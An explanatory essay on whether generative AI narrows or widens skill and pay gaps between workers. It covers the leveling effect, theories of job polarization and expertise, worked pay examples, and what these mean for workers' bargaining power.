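# Does generative AI compress or widen skill gaps, and what follows for human power

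## Four gaps that generative AI could change, and what bargaining power means

Generative AI is software, trained on large amounts of existing material, that produces text, computer code, images or advice on request. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists have studied how generative AI affects the people who work with it. Much of this research is about whether it helps weaker workers catch up with stronger ones or lets the stronger ones pull further ahead.

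The record of earlier computers suggests that gaps will widen. According to the theory of job polarization, computers took over much of the work in the middle of the wage scale while employment grew above and below it. Brookings' *AI's impact on income inequality in the US* puts automation's share of the rise in American wage inequality over the last 40 years at about 50 to 70 percent. Yet when researchers give generative AI to everyone doing the same job, beginners and weak performers often gain the most, a result commonly called the leveling effect.

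The experiments mostly measured how much work people got done, or how well they did it, rather than what they were paid. MIT Sloan reports an argument by the researcher Nathan Wilmers that if the software gives the biggest boost to the previously worst performers, it will probably compress pay scales over time. That prediction may turn out to be right, but it goes beyond what most of the experiments measured. The theory of job polarization is about which jobs exist and what they pay, so it and the experimental findings could both be correct.

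### Rules and examples

A task is a unit of work, such as answering a customer's question about a refund, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Economists call a task routine if a programmer can write down the steps for doing it, and conventional software can do only routine tasks. Adding up a payroll is routine, but calming an angry customer is not, because nobody can write down the steps for it.

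*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) explains that machine learning gets round the problem by inferring what to do from examples. A large language model, the kind of generative AI behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. A developer can then train it further on a company's own customer chats, marked to show which ones resolved the customer's issue. The trained model can offer a beginner something close to what an experienced colleague would have written. This is a reason to expect a different pattern from the one seen with earlier computers, although the same ability might also let an employer do without the beginner.

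### Four gaps and a share

The performance gap is the difference between workers' results on a task, with whatever tools they are allowed to use. Its size depends on which results one counts. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, measuring how long chats took, how customers rated them, and whether a customer came back with the same issue within three days. A tool could narrow the gap in speed but leave the gap in problems solved unchanged.

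Unaided skill is what a worker can do without AI, and the gap in it can stay wide while the performance gap closes. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) separate the two in an experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Only some had an AI assistant. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without one. The email replies measure performance. The follow-up answers come closer to measuring unaided skill, though only on a problem the participants had worked on minutes earlier, and Cruces and colleagues do not present them as a general test of learning.

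The pay gap is the difference in wages between workers or between occupations. Pay only loosely follows performance. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, support agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets, and managers put the bonuses at 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay. An agent who solves more cases might therefore earn more, at least until the company raises the targets, which managers said was common when too many agents hit them. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that AI could greatly raise the output of well-paid office work and barely affect low-paid service jobs. The pay gap between occupations would then widen even as performance evened out within each of them.

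The hiring gap is the difference in who gets jobs, for example between beginners and experienced workers. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish several ways an employer can open this gap. The employer can stop recruiting young people, leave posts empty when people quit, or dismiss young people it already employs. All of these can lead to the same headcount, but a recruitment freeze hurts people who are still outside the firm, while dismissals hurt those inside. The gap is also relative, so it widens when older workers' employment in an occupation grows and young workers' employment stays flat, even if no young worker loses a job. It can also have delayed effects, since many people get their training in entry-level jobs.

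A fifth quantity is the labor share, the part of total income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital such as buildings, machines, software and company shares. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, which was 53.8 percent at the end of 2025. Even if every worker earned the same wage, the labor share could be high or low. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes how the labor share might fall while pay becomes more equal, because when AI takes over a task from a worker, part of the income from that task passes to the owners of capital.

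### Two support agents

An invented example shows how little you can infer from one of these quantities about the others. A company employs two support agents, a beginner who solves 2 cases an hour and a veteran who solves 3. After the company gives both an AI assistant, the beginner solves 2.7 and the veteran 3.1. The performance gap shrinks from 1 case an hour to 0.4, and the veteran goes from being 50 percent faster than the beginner to about 15 percent faster. Their combined output rises from 5 cases an hour to 5.8.

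In this example, customers pay the company $10 a case, of which $6 goes to the agent who solved it, so the beginner earns $12 an hour and the veteran $18. Ignoring all other costs, including the price of the AI, the labor share is 60 percent, and the employer decides what happens next.

| What the employer does | Beginner's hourly pay | Veteran's hourly pay | Pay gap | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
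| Before the AI assistant | $12.00 | $18.00 | $6.00 | 60% |
| Pays both more, still at $6 a case | $16.20 | $18.60 | $2.40 | 60% |
| Keeps wages and hires fewer people for the same number of cases | $12.00 | $18.00 | $6.00 | 52% |
| Replaces the veteran with a second beginner | $12.00 | none employed | none | 44% |
| Keeps wages and cuts the price to $8.62 a case | $12.00 | $18.00 | $6.00 | 60% |

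Based on Wilmers's argument, we would expect both agents to be paid more. The beginner gets a large raise, the veteran gets a small one, and the pay gap falls by more than half. This can happen only if customers bring the extra cases and keep paying $10 for each.

If the company hires fewer people, a large team made up of such pairs can solve the same number of cases in about 14 percent fewer working hours. The pay gap does not change. The effect on the hiring gap depends on which jobs the company cuts. If it shrinks by not hiring beginners, it excludes the group that the AI helped most.

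Replacing the veteran removes both the pay gap and the performance gap, since the team now consists of two people who each solve 2.7 cases for $12 an hour. Beginners have gained a job, but the veteran is out of work, and the labor share has fallen further than in any other row. The table also omits the effect on future training. The developers of the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied gave extra weight to top performers' chats when they trained it, so a company that gets rid of its veterans may run short of good examples for the next version.

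A gap can also narrow without anyone improving. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, describes a "selection effect": if weak performers have to leave because they cannot adapt to AI, the people who remain are more alike.

Cutting the price passes the gain to customers. Whether the agents keep their jobs then depends on how many more cases come in. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) explain that, in general, a technology that makes workers more productive can raise employment if lower prices lead consumers to buy much more. Lower prices might have this effect in customer support, because long waits and poor service currently put people off asking for help.

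The same measurement, 2.7 and 3.1 cases an hour with the tool, is compatible with every one of these outcomes.

### How researchers measure the effect of a tool

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign the tool at random. This makes the two groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the tool is the cause. Alibaba assigned its AI assistant to agents this way, but the agents could adopt, edit or ignore its suggestions. Ni and colleagues therefore report two effects. The effect of access is the difference in results between all the agents who could use the assistant and all those who could not. The effect of use is the assistant's effect on agents who used it because they had access. It is usually larger, because the effect of access also averages in agents who didn't use the assistant.

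Companies often won't assign a tool by lottery, but they do introduce it to different people at different times. Economists call this a staggered rollout, and the workers still waiting for the tool serve as the comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied one covering 5,172 support agents. Only two people ran the training sessions, so access to the assistant spread slowly, from about 5 percent of the average team in October 2020 to about 70 percent by January 2021. The researchers compared the change in each agent's results after the assistant arrived with the change over the same months among agents without it.

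A staggered rollout is weaker evidence than a lottery because somebody chose the order, in this case the managers. Agents who later got the assistant were solving 2.0 cases an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Comparing changes instead of levels removes that head start, provided that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace, which nobody can observe directly.

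Studies measure work in different units, such as cases solved per hour for support agents or grades on a rater's scale for written reports. Researchers therefore often state effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how far the results in a group typically spread around their average. Suppose the agents in a call center solve an average of 2.5 cases an hour, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If their results follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them solve between 2 and 3 cases an hour. A tool that adds 0.25 cases an hour has an effect of half a standard deviation, enough to lift an average agent above about 69 percent of the agents without it.

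The size of a standard deviation depends on how much the group varies. If agents differed twice as much from one another, the same quarter of a case would be only a quarter of a standard deviation. Half a standard deviation among consultants at a single firm may therefore be a smaller improvement than half a standard deviation among adults with very different schooling. Cruces and colleagues use the standard deviation among less-educated participants who worked without AI as their unit.

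None of these methods measures what the employer decides next. As Lichtinger observes, an experiment that gives people a tool keeps them in the same job, doing the same task. It therefore misses companies that decide not to fill a post. Seniors and juniors also tend to do different work (a new lawyer drafts memos, a partner looks after clients), so giving both the same test misses the possibility that AI mainly takes over the junior's work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't include wages, the overall demand for labor or the skills of the people the company hired.

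### Outside options and bargaining power

Which row of the table comes true depends on customers, competitors, and how badly the employer and the agents need each other. That need depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. CORE Econ's textbook section *The importance of options outside of the game* gives the example of a metal producer that chooses how much to pollute the town where its workers live. The firm earns more when it pollutes more, but beyond some point its workers would be better off moving away. If good jobs open up elsewhere, workers would leave at a lower level of pollution, so the firm has to run a cleaner plant, which benefits them even if none of them takes a new job.

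Bargaining power is the ability to get a good share of what two sides produce together, because the other side would lose by walking away. CORE Econ's *Glossary* relates it to "economic rents", which are what each side gains from the deal beyond what its next-best alternative would give it.

In the example, the AI assistant improves the employer's outside option. Without it, a replacement for the veteran solved a third fewer cases. With it, the replacement solves 13 percent fewer, so threatening to leave gives the veteran less bargaining power. The beginner is more useful than before, but so is every other beginner with the same software. Being more useful helps a beginner ask for a raise only if other companies are competing to hire beginners. If the software could handle customers alone, the employer could do without both agents.

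This is why the question interests people concerned mainly with human power rather than wages. Some of them fear gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. They reason partly that people have influence because others need their work. A leveling effect might spread that influence more widely by letting many more people do valuable work, but it might equally make each of them easier to replace. Polarization is ambiguous too, since it can make workers very unequal while employers still depend heavily on workers as a group.

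## Why computers shrank middle-wage work: the theory of job polarization

Economists first blamed rising pay gaps on a shortage of educated workers. New technology raises the demand for such workers, schools and colleges raise the supply, and the pay gap between graduates and everyone else depends on which grows faster. The economist Jan Tinbergen described this race in the 1970s, and Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz used it in 2008 to explain a century of American pay in *The Race between Education and Technology*. Economists call technology that favors educated workers "skill-biased". According to the Center for American Progress (2010), schooling in the United States kept up with the demand for skill in the 1950s and 1960s but fell behind from the late 1970s, especially among men, and wage inequality rose sharply.

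In 1992 Katz and Kevin Murphy put the race into an equation:

ln(graduate wage / non-graduate wage) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(graduates / non-graduates)]

D stands for the relative demand for graduates, and σ measures how easily employers can substitute one kind of worker for the other. Katz and Murphy estimated σ at about 1.4 from American data for 1963 to 1987. If demand doesn't change, a 1 percent rise in the relative number of graduates therefore lowers their relative pay by about 0.7 percent.

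The equation fitted those years well, but economists cannot observe D directly, so they inferred it from the wages it was supposed to explain. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, complain that calling technology skill-biased "merely labels the correlation without explaining its cause". The model behind the equation also implies that when technology makes graduates more productive, other workers' wages rise too, yet the real wages of American men without a degree fell in the 1980s. And because the model divides workers only into graduates and everyone else, it cannot explain why the American median wage lost ground to low wages as well as high ones from the late 1980s.

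### What a programmer can write down

Autor and colleagues started from what computers do. Their first example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a portrait of Jacquard. They argued that modern computers, though much faster and cheaper, still needed somebody to specify every step in advance.

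Whether a task is routine matters because some of our knowledge is tacit, meaning that we can't put it into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." In 2003, driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a check were good examples of nonroutine tasks.

Computers help with much nonroutine analytical and managerial work. For example, a lawyer who can search every relevant case does better legal research. Cleaning is also nonroutine, but computers do little to help with it and don't replace cleaners either.

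Autor and colleagues capture the main mechanism in a small model:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Output Q depends on routine labor R, computers C and nonroutine labor N. R and C are added together because a computer can do exactly what a routine worker does. Employers will therefore pay no more for a unit of routine work than for the computing that could replace it, so the routine wage equals the price of computing. When that price falls, nonroutine workers gain because each has more routine input to work with. If β, the share of output paid to nonroutine labor, is one half, the two wages multiplied together always equal one quarter. Halving the price of computing then halves the pay for a unit of routine work and doubles the pay for a unit of nonroutine work. In practice computers are less perfect substitutes for routine workers, but wages move in the same directions.

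Autor and colleagues combined official descriptions of what each American occupation involves with data on who worked in it from 1960 to 1998. Their ideal test would have compared two identical economies with no outside trade, only one of which got cheap computers. They found that work shifted from routine to nonroutine tasks, mostly in the industries that computerized fastest. The shift was small in the 1960s, before computers spread, and sped up in each later decade. It also happened at every level of education, so the growing number of graduates cannot be the main reason for it. They estimate that the change in tasks explains 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

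### Lousy and lovely jobs

This explains why employers wanted more graduates, but it also has an implication for badly paid work. In *Lousy and Lovely Jobs* (2007), Maarten Goos and Alan Manning pointed out that routine jobs, such as clerical work and skilled factory work, tend to pay middling wages, while many of the worst-paid jobs, such as cleaning and bar work, are nonroutine. Computers should therefore reduce employment in middle-wage jobs but not in the best- or worst-paid ones, and Goos and Manning found this pattern in British employment since 1975.

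In a 2013 paper, David Autor and David Dorn compared local labor markets in the United States to see what happened to workers who would once have held middle-wage jobs. Places that had specialized in routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service occupations such as food service, cleaning and security. Nationally, these occupations' share of working hours grew by about 30 percent between 1980 and 2005.

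Autor and Dorn argued that pay in low-wage service jobs need not fall as displaced workers move into them. Computers make goods cheaper, and people spend some of what they save on services that goods can't easily replace, such as haircuts and restaurant meals. Demand for service workers therefore rises along with the supply, so their wages can rise or fall.

### Three groups of workers and two boundaries

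The standard formal model is from a 2011 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Autor. They order all the tasks in the economy by complexity, from 0 to 1, and divide workers into low-, medium- and high-skill groups. More skilled workers may be better at everything, but their advantage is greatest in complex tasks. Employers therefore give low-skill workers the tasks from 0 up to a boundary I_L, medium-skill workers those between I_L and a second boundary I_H, and high-skill workers the rest. At each boundary, the task costs the same whichever of the two neighboring groups does it.

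In the simplest version, every task receives the same share of total spending Y. A group's share of income is then its share of the tasks, and its members divide that income equally. If L, M and H are the numbers of workers in the groups, their wages are:

- low-skill wage = I_L × Y / L
- medium-skill wage = (I_H − I_L) × Y / M
- high-skill wage = (1 − I_H) × Y / H

If machines become the cheapest way to do a range of tasks in the middle, medium-skill workers lose those tasks and their relative wage falls. At the lower wage, employers profit from using them for some tasks just outside the old boundaries, so I_L moves down and I_H moves up. This shifts part of the loss to low- and high-skill workers, but medium-skill wages still fall relative to both. The gap between high-skill and low-skill pay can widen or narrow, depending on whether the displaced workers are better at high-skill or low-skill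 tasks.

For example, an economy might have ten workers in each group and at first produce $1,000 of output an hour. Machines then take over 15 percent of tasks, all from the middle, and output rises by 12 percent.

| | Tasks before | Hourly pay before | Tasks after | Hourly pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill workers | 20% | $20.00 | 18% | $20.16 |
| Medium-skill workers | 30% | $30.00 | 20% | $22.40 |
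| High-skill workers | 50% | $50.00 | 47% | $52.64 |
| Machines | 0% | – | 15% | – |

Pay has polarized. Low-skill workers gain slightly, but only because total output grew enough to make up for the tasks they lost to new competitors. If output had grown by 5 percent instead of 12, pay would have fallen for all three groups.

The labor share has also fallen, from 100 to 85 percent, because the owners of the machines now collect the income from the automated tasks. In *A task-based approach to inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo define automation as technology that expands the set of tasks capital can perform, and they use this framework to explain both inequality and the decline in labor's share of American income.

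### How much of the change automation explains

Middle-skill jobs fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012, according to a 2015 article by Autor. He counted four groups of occupations as middle-skill: sales, office work, skilled production and repair, and machine operation and laboring.

It is harder to establish how much this affects pay. The estimate that Brookings reports comes from another 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*. They divided American workers into 500 groups by traits such as education, age and sex, and estimated how much of each group's work automation had displaced. The estimate was high for groups that did a lot of routine work in industries that automated quickly. Groups that lost more tasks had worse wage growth, and these losses account for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the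 wage structure since 1980.

That is a large effect, but "wage structure" here means differences in average pay between the groups. The estimate leaves out the growing pay differences among people of the same age, sex and education, so it doesn't quite measure automation's share of all wage inequality.

### Do occupations explain wage inequality at all?

Some economists doubt that polarization has much to do with wage inequality. In 2013 Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt made this case in a report for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. They argued that if the theory is right, relative wages should rise in occupations that employers want more of, and those changes should show up in the overall distribution of wages. They found little or no connection between demand for an occupation and its relative wages, or between those wages and the overall distribution.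 Changes in pay within occupations were much more important to wage inequality.

In *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn (2019) found that 86 percent of the increase in American wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 happened within detailed occupations. An occupation's average wage is a poor guide to what its workers earn. In 1983, only three of 330 occupations had an average wage at or below the 10th percentile of all workers' wages.

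So Hunt and Nunn sorted individual workers by hourly wage instead, using cutoffs adjusted only for inflation. The middle group shrank, as expected, but the top group grew a lot and the bottom group shrank slightly. That looks more like people moving up than like polarization. Women have moved up since 1982, while men moved down in the 1980s and then up a little between 1992 and 2003.

Hunt and Nunn also argue that the apparent growth of low-wage occupations before 2000 comes from a break in the data. Officials redefined the occupation codes in 2000, and the old codes cannot be reliably matched to the new ones. Accounting for this, Hunt and Nunn find an upward trend in low-wage occupations only between 2002 and 2012, long after both computerization and the rise in inequality had begun.

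This disagreement is partly about what "polarization" means. Some researchers require only that the middle grow more slowly than both ends. Hunt and Nunn require the bottom to grow as a share of employment, since displaced workers are supposed to end up there. They do find that workers without a college education have become more likely to work in low-wage occupations. Rising education levels might therefore be hiding a push into low-wage work, though Hunt and Nunn think this would be difficult to test.

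Defenders of the theory have also become more careful about wages. By 2015 Autor was writing that polarized employment should not generally polarize wages except in tight labor markets. Canada fits this weaker version. Green and Sand (2013), in *Has the Canadian Labour Market Polarized?*, found that from 1981 employment grew faster in high-paying and low-paying occupations than in the middle. But until 2005 pay grew fastest at the top and slowest at the bottom, as it might if displaced workers were crowding into badly paid jobs. However, because this version of the theory allows wages at the bottom to rise or fall, neither outcome is much evidence for it.

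Bosquet, Maarek and Moiteaux (2021) offer a better reply to the point about occupations. They compared American areas with more and fewer routine jobs and found that the decline of routine work lowered wages for people with no college education and for those with less than four years of college. Only 10 to 20 percent of the effect came from workers moving to worse occupations or industries. Most of it occurred within occupations and industries, including in manual service jobs. If so, automation could cause much of wage inequality without greatly changing the average pay of one occupation relative to another, and the 86 percent figure would no longer be evidence against this.

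Even then, automation would not be the only influence on pay, since minimum wages and unions also matter. *Rapid wage growth at the bottom has offset rising US inequality* (2022) reports that US earnings inequality stopped rising in the preceding decade because low-wage workers got unusually fast raises, although the main forces that had been increasing inequality continued.

### Leveling inside routine jobs

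The models discussed so far assume that machines replace routine workers. Danieli (2026), in *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality*, assumes instead that machines replace the workers' skill. Cashiers used to need arithmetic, but the register now does the sums. The job still exists, but being good at arithmetic no longer raises a cashier's pay.

In Danieli's model, a routine worker's output φ depends on skill θ and technology τ. The key quantity is

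ε = ∂² ln φ / ∂θ ∂τ

which measures how better technology changes the payoff to skill. If ε is zero, technology raises every routine worker's output by the same percentage. If ε is positive, the more skilled workers pull ahead. If it is negative, the less skilled catch up, which is the leveling effect again.

A negative ε would solve a puzzle about polarization. Routine workers were spread almost evenly across the bottom half of the wage distribution, so a technology that hurt them all equally should have lowered wages across that whole half, not just in the middle. If the technology removes the reward for skill, the best-paid routine workers, who earned middle wages, lose most.

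It would also explain why the median wage stopped falling relative to low wages around 2000, even though routine jobs kept disappearing. As the payoff to skill in routine occupations fell, skilled workers left and less skilled workers joined. Eventually even the best-paid routine workers were no longer middle earners, so further losses affected the bottom of the wage distribution instead of the middle. And because the least skilled routine workers could gain, average pay in routine occupations didn't have to fall much.

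To test this, Danieli used a survey that followed American workers from 1980 to 2017. The statistical model estimates each worker's skill and lets the payoff to skill vary by year and type of occupation. In routine occupations, this payoff fell sharply from the late 1980s and kept falling for more than two decades. The average skill of routine workers also fell, ending up below that of workers in manual occupations.

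Danieli then measured how much of wage polarization this explains, using skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, which rises when wages spread out at the top and bunch together at the bottom. About 78 percent of the increase in skewness came from the growing tendency of well-paid occupations to have more unequal pay than badly paid ones. This happened mainly because pay within routine occupations became more equal. Danieli concludes that skill-replacing technology can explain 93 percent of wage polarization. That figure refers to the change in the distribution's shape, not the total rise in inequality, and the main model treats skill as a single quantity. But the model does account for changes within occupations, which the critics had found missing.

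If Danieli is right, the history of computers is consistent with the leveling effect, because computers narrowed pay gaps within routine jobs. This narrowing is part of why middle-wage workers fell behind. For example, the pay gap between two cashiers can close because the better one's pay falls.

### When nobody has to write the rules

Everyone in this debate assumed that nonroutine work was hard to automate. Autor and colleagues wrote in 2003 that tasks requiring creativity or complex communication did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computerization. In a footnote, they described neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, as still under development and said they had played little part in the computer revolution. Speech recognition software at the time could barely follow a conversation.

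Generative AI learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. In lecture slides titled *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Autor identifies tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice, as what separates AI from traditional computing. This difference exposes different workers to automation than earlier computing did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared measures of AI exposure, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and found growing agreement that high-wage jobs are more exposed. They also stress that these measures don't show whether AI will replace those workers or help them.

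If generative AI replaces high-skill workers in some of their tasks, the model with two boundaries still applies, but the machines now enter at the top. High-skill workers then compete for some tasks that medium-skill workers used to do, and medium-skill workers move into some low-skill tasks, so both boundaries shift down.

Suppose machines in the earlier economy, with ten workers in each group, take 15 percent of tasks from the high-skill range instead of the middle, leaving high-skill workers with 39 percent of tasks, medium-skill workers with 27 percent and low-skill workers with 19 percent. If output again rises by 12 percent, high-skill pay falls from $50 to $43.68 an hour, medium-skill pay rises slightly to $30.24 and low-skill pay rises to $21.28. The best-paid workers used to earn two and a half times as much as the worst-paid and now earn about twice as much.

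Pay in this economy polarizes when machines take over the middle group's tasks and compresses when they take over the top group's. The labor share falls to 85 percent in both cases. If machines took tasks from all three groups in the right proportions, the pay gaps between workers would stay the same, but the labor share would still fall.

New tasks could offset some of this. In *Tasks At Work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) treat new tasks and automation as central to recent labor market trends. In the model, new tasks that only people can do raise labor's share again, and if those tasks are complex enough to need high-skill workers, they would also widen the pay gap that automation had narrowed.

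The model is less useful for comparing two people in the same profession. It treats all high-skill workers as identical, so a junior lawyer and a partner earn the same wage and lose the same amount when a machine can draft contracts. In a real law firm, the effect on each would depend on whether the AI took over the work that requires expertise or the routine work that fills much of an expert's time.

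## How one tool can narrow some pay gaps and widen others: models of expertise

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both did a lot of routine work. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock and worked out prices. Computers took over much of this work in both jobs. By 2018 the two occupations had moved in opposite directions, which the routine-task model gives no reason to expect.

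| | Employment in 1980 | Employment in 2018 | Real hourly pay in 1980 | Real hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for people. Accounting clerks still solved problems and made decisions, which took specialized training, while inventory clerks still counted, stocked and weighed things, which most adults can do.

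Expertise here means knowledge or competence that is both useful and scarce. In lecture slides from March 2026, Autor and Thompson compare crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent collisions, but far fewer people can do the controller's job. The median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year, and the median controller earns $137,380.

### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Autor and Thompson's theory depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the other way round. The second is that the tasks in an occupation are bundled, so each worker has to do all the tasks that machines don't. For example, most professionals file their own travel expenses, because only the traveler knows what each receipt was for. Because of bundling, one hard task can keep people out of a job even if they could do the rest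 of it.

In a made-up example, an occupation has four tasks that need expertise of 1, 2, 3 and 4, an average of 2.5. Workers qualify if their expertise is at least that average. The town has 200 workers, with expertise spread evenly from 0 to 5, so 100 of them qualify. Half of those take the job, and they share the $1,000 an hour that customers spend on the work.

| | Average expertise | Qualified workers | Employed workers | Hourly pay |
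|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2.5 | 100 | 50 | $20.00 |
| A machine takes the easiest task | 3 | 80 | 40 | $25.00 |
| A machine takes the hardest task | 2 | 120 | 60 | $16.67 |

In both cases the machine does one task in four, so a measure that only counted automated tasks would rate them the same. But the workers who keep their jobs get a raise in one case and a pay cut in the other. Some people also gain in the case with the pay cut, since 20 more can now do work they couldn't do before.

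The table holds customers' spending fixed. In practice, the machine makes each worker more productive, and lower prices may lead customers to spend more. If they spent $1,200 an hour, pay would rise from $20 to $30 if the machine took the easiest task, but stay at $20 if it took the hardest. This is why Autor and Thompson predict that pay will rise when machines take inexpert tasks, but stay flat or fall when they take expert ones.

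Taxi drivers are their example of an occupation that lost its hardest task, because satellite navigation made detailed knowledge of local streets unnecessary. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson describes the result as lower wages but many more drivers. In the 2026 slides, employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs was 40 percent above its 1980 level in 2000 and 249 percent above it in 2018. Their pay fell only relative to pay in other occupations. Between 2000 and 2018, it rose from 12 to 16 percent above its 1980 level, while pay in other occupations rose from 13 to 20 percent above. Ride-hailing apps also spread during this period, so navigation software was probably not the only cause.

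In the four-task example, the average determines who qualifies, but in Autor and Thompson's formal model, the hardest remaining task does. Under that rule, only 40 of the 200 workers could do the job at first. Removing the hardest task would double that number to 80, while removing the easiest would leave it unchanged. In the formal model, losing easy tasks therefore raises pay by making the existing experts more productive, not by shrinking the pool of qualified workers, and the experts' employment falls only relative to occupations that machines have opened to newcomers. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that their data measure average expertise, which they use as a stand-in for the maximum.

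### How experts can gain for years and then lose

The formal model labels each occupation by the expertise φ that its hardest task needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Machines can do every expert task up to a level I, which rises as technology improves. A worker with expertise e can do the job if

max(e, I) ≥ φ

In other words, either the worker has enough expertise or machines have made it unnecessary. While I is below φ, each advance in automation takes over more of the job's easier expert tasks, and the workers' pay rises. When I reaches φ, machines take over the last expert task, so anyone can enter the job and pay drops to the level of jobs that need no expertise. Under these assumptions, an expert could benefit from automation for years and then lose the whole pay premium at once.

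The share of the occupation's income that goes to the owners of machines rises during the good years too. Until I reaches φ, it is

I / [φ + θ(1 − φ)]

where θ determines how much of the work needs no expertise but still needs a person. Autor and Thompson set θ at 1.5 when they plot the model. For an occupation with φ = 0.8, the owners' share is then 18 percent when I is 0.2 and 55 percent when I is 0.6. Pay rises over the same interval. Experts who judged their position only by their wages would miss that labor's share of the income was shrinking.

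These results depend on the favorable assumptions that capital is productive enough, that customers buy enough more of an occupation's output when it gets cheaper, and that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines never do.

### What happened in 303 occupations

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson used the wording of official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to measure how much expertise each task requires. Experts tend to use words that are rare in ordinary writing but common in their own field, such as "elasticity," which appears mostly in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing on many subjects, so it counts as less specialized. A task gets a high score if its description contains many rare, specialized words.

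Occupations with higher scores do pay more, even when their workers have similar education. But the method sounds crude, and it makes some strange mistakes. Managers get low scores for vague duties such as "prepare plans". In the 2026 slides, singing a cappella scores much higher than monitoring the arrival and departure of aircraft.

Autor and Thompson then identified which tasks each occupation had lost and which it had gained, using software that compares the meaning of sentences. File clerks, for example, no longer operated keypunch machines in 2018 but entered data into computer systems. The researchers compared these changes with changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2018 in 303 occupations covering almost all American workers.

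Autor and Thompson found that when an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 percent relative to other occupations. This estimate, which also appears in the journal version, holds constant the change in the number of tasks and allows for different trends in 12 broad groups of occupations. Without the adjustment for the number of tasks, the estimate is about 16 percent, as in the 2026 slides.

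A one-standard-deviation change in expertise is large, since the expertise required by the average American job rose by only about 0.03 standard deviations over the whole period. The effect therefore matters more for pay gaps between occupations than for the general level of pay. Even for those gaps, changes in expertise account for only about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth that the other factors leave unexplained.

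The number of tasks in an occupation affects employment differently than their difficulty does. Expanding an occupation's tasks by 10 percent predicts 3.3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more employment, as we would expect if employers wanted more of that work. Raising the expertise it requires by a tenth of a standard deviation predicts 1.8 percent higher pay but 5.1 percent lower employment, which fits the idea that higher requirements keep people out.

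These are correlations, and something else might have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore also calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks. Accounting clerks and payroll clerks earned similar wages in 1980, but losing those tasks would have raised the expertise of accounting clerks by about two standard deviations and lowered that of payroll clerks by about two. Across all occupations, relative pay rose where this calculation predicted a gain in expertise and fell where it predicted a loss.

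This helps explain why employment in routine occupations shrank without a consistent fall in their relative wages, a puzzle that critics of job polarization had raised. If computers took the easy part of some routine jobs and the hard part of others, we should expect some of those wages to rise and others to fall.

The evidence on employment is weaker. In the test based on routine tasks, the predicted effect is clear only after Autor and Thompson drop four occupations in which employment collapsed, including telephone operators. Dropping them is awkward because automation went furthest in these occupations, and because the model assumes that people always keep some tasks in every job.

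Autor and Thompson also can't tell how much of the change in pay comes from paying the same workers differently and how much from a change in who does the job. Inventory clerks' average pay might have fallen partly because less expert people took the job, which could have been a step up for them.

### A race between productivity and scarcity

Generative AI can lower the expertise a job needs by advising the person doing it, without taking over any of the tasks. With guidance from an AI system, a nurse practitioner might handle parts of a diagnosis that used to require a physician. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, add this possibility to Autor and Thompson's theory and try to estimate its effect on pay across the economy.

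They describe a race between productivity and scarcity. AI raises the output of the people in an occupation, which tends to raise their pay. It also lets more people into the occupation, which tends to reduce it. In slightly simplified notation, the direct effect on an occupation's pay is

percentage change in pay ≈ [(σ − 1) × P − N] / (σ + ε)

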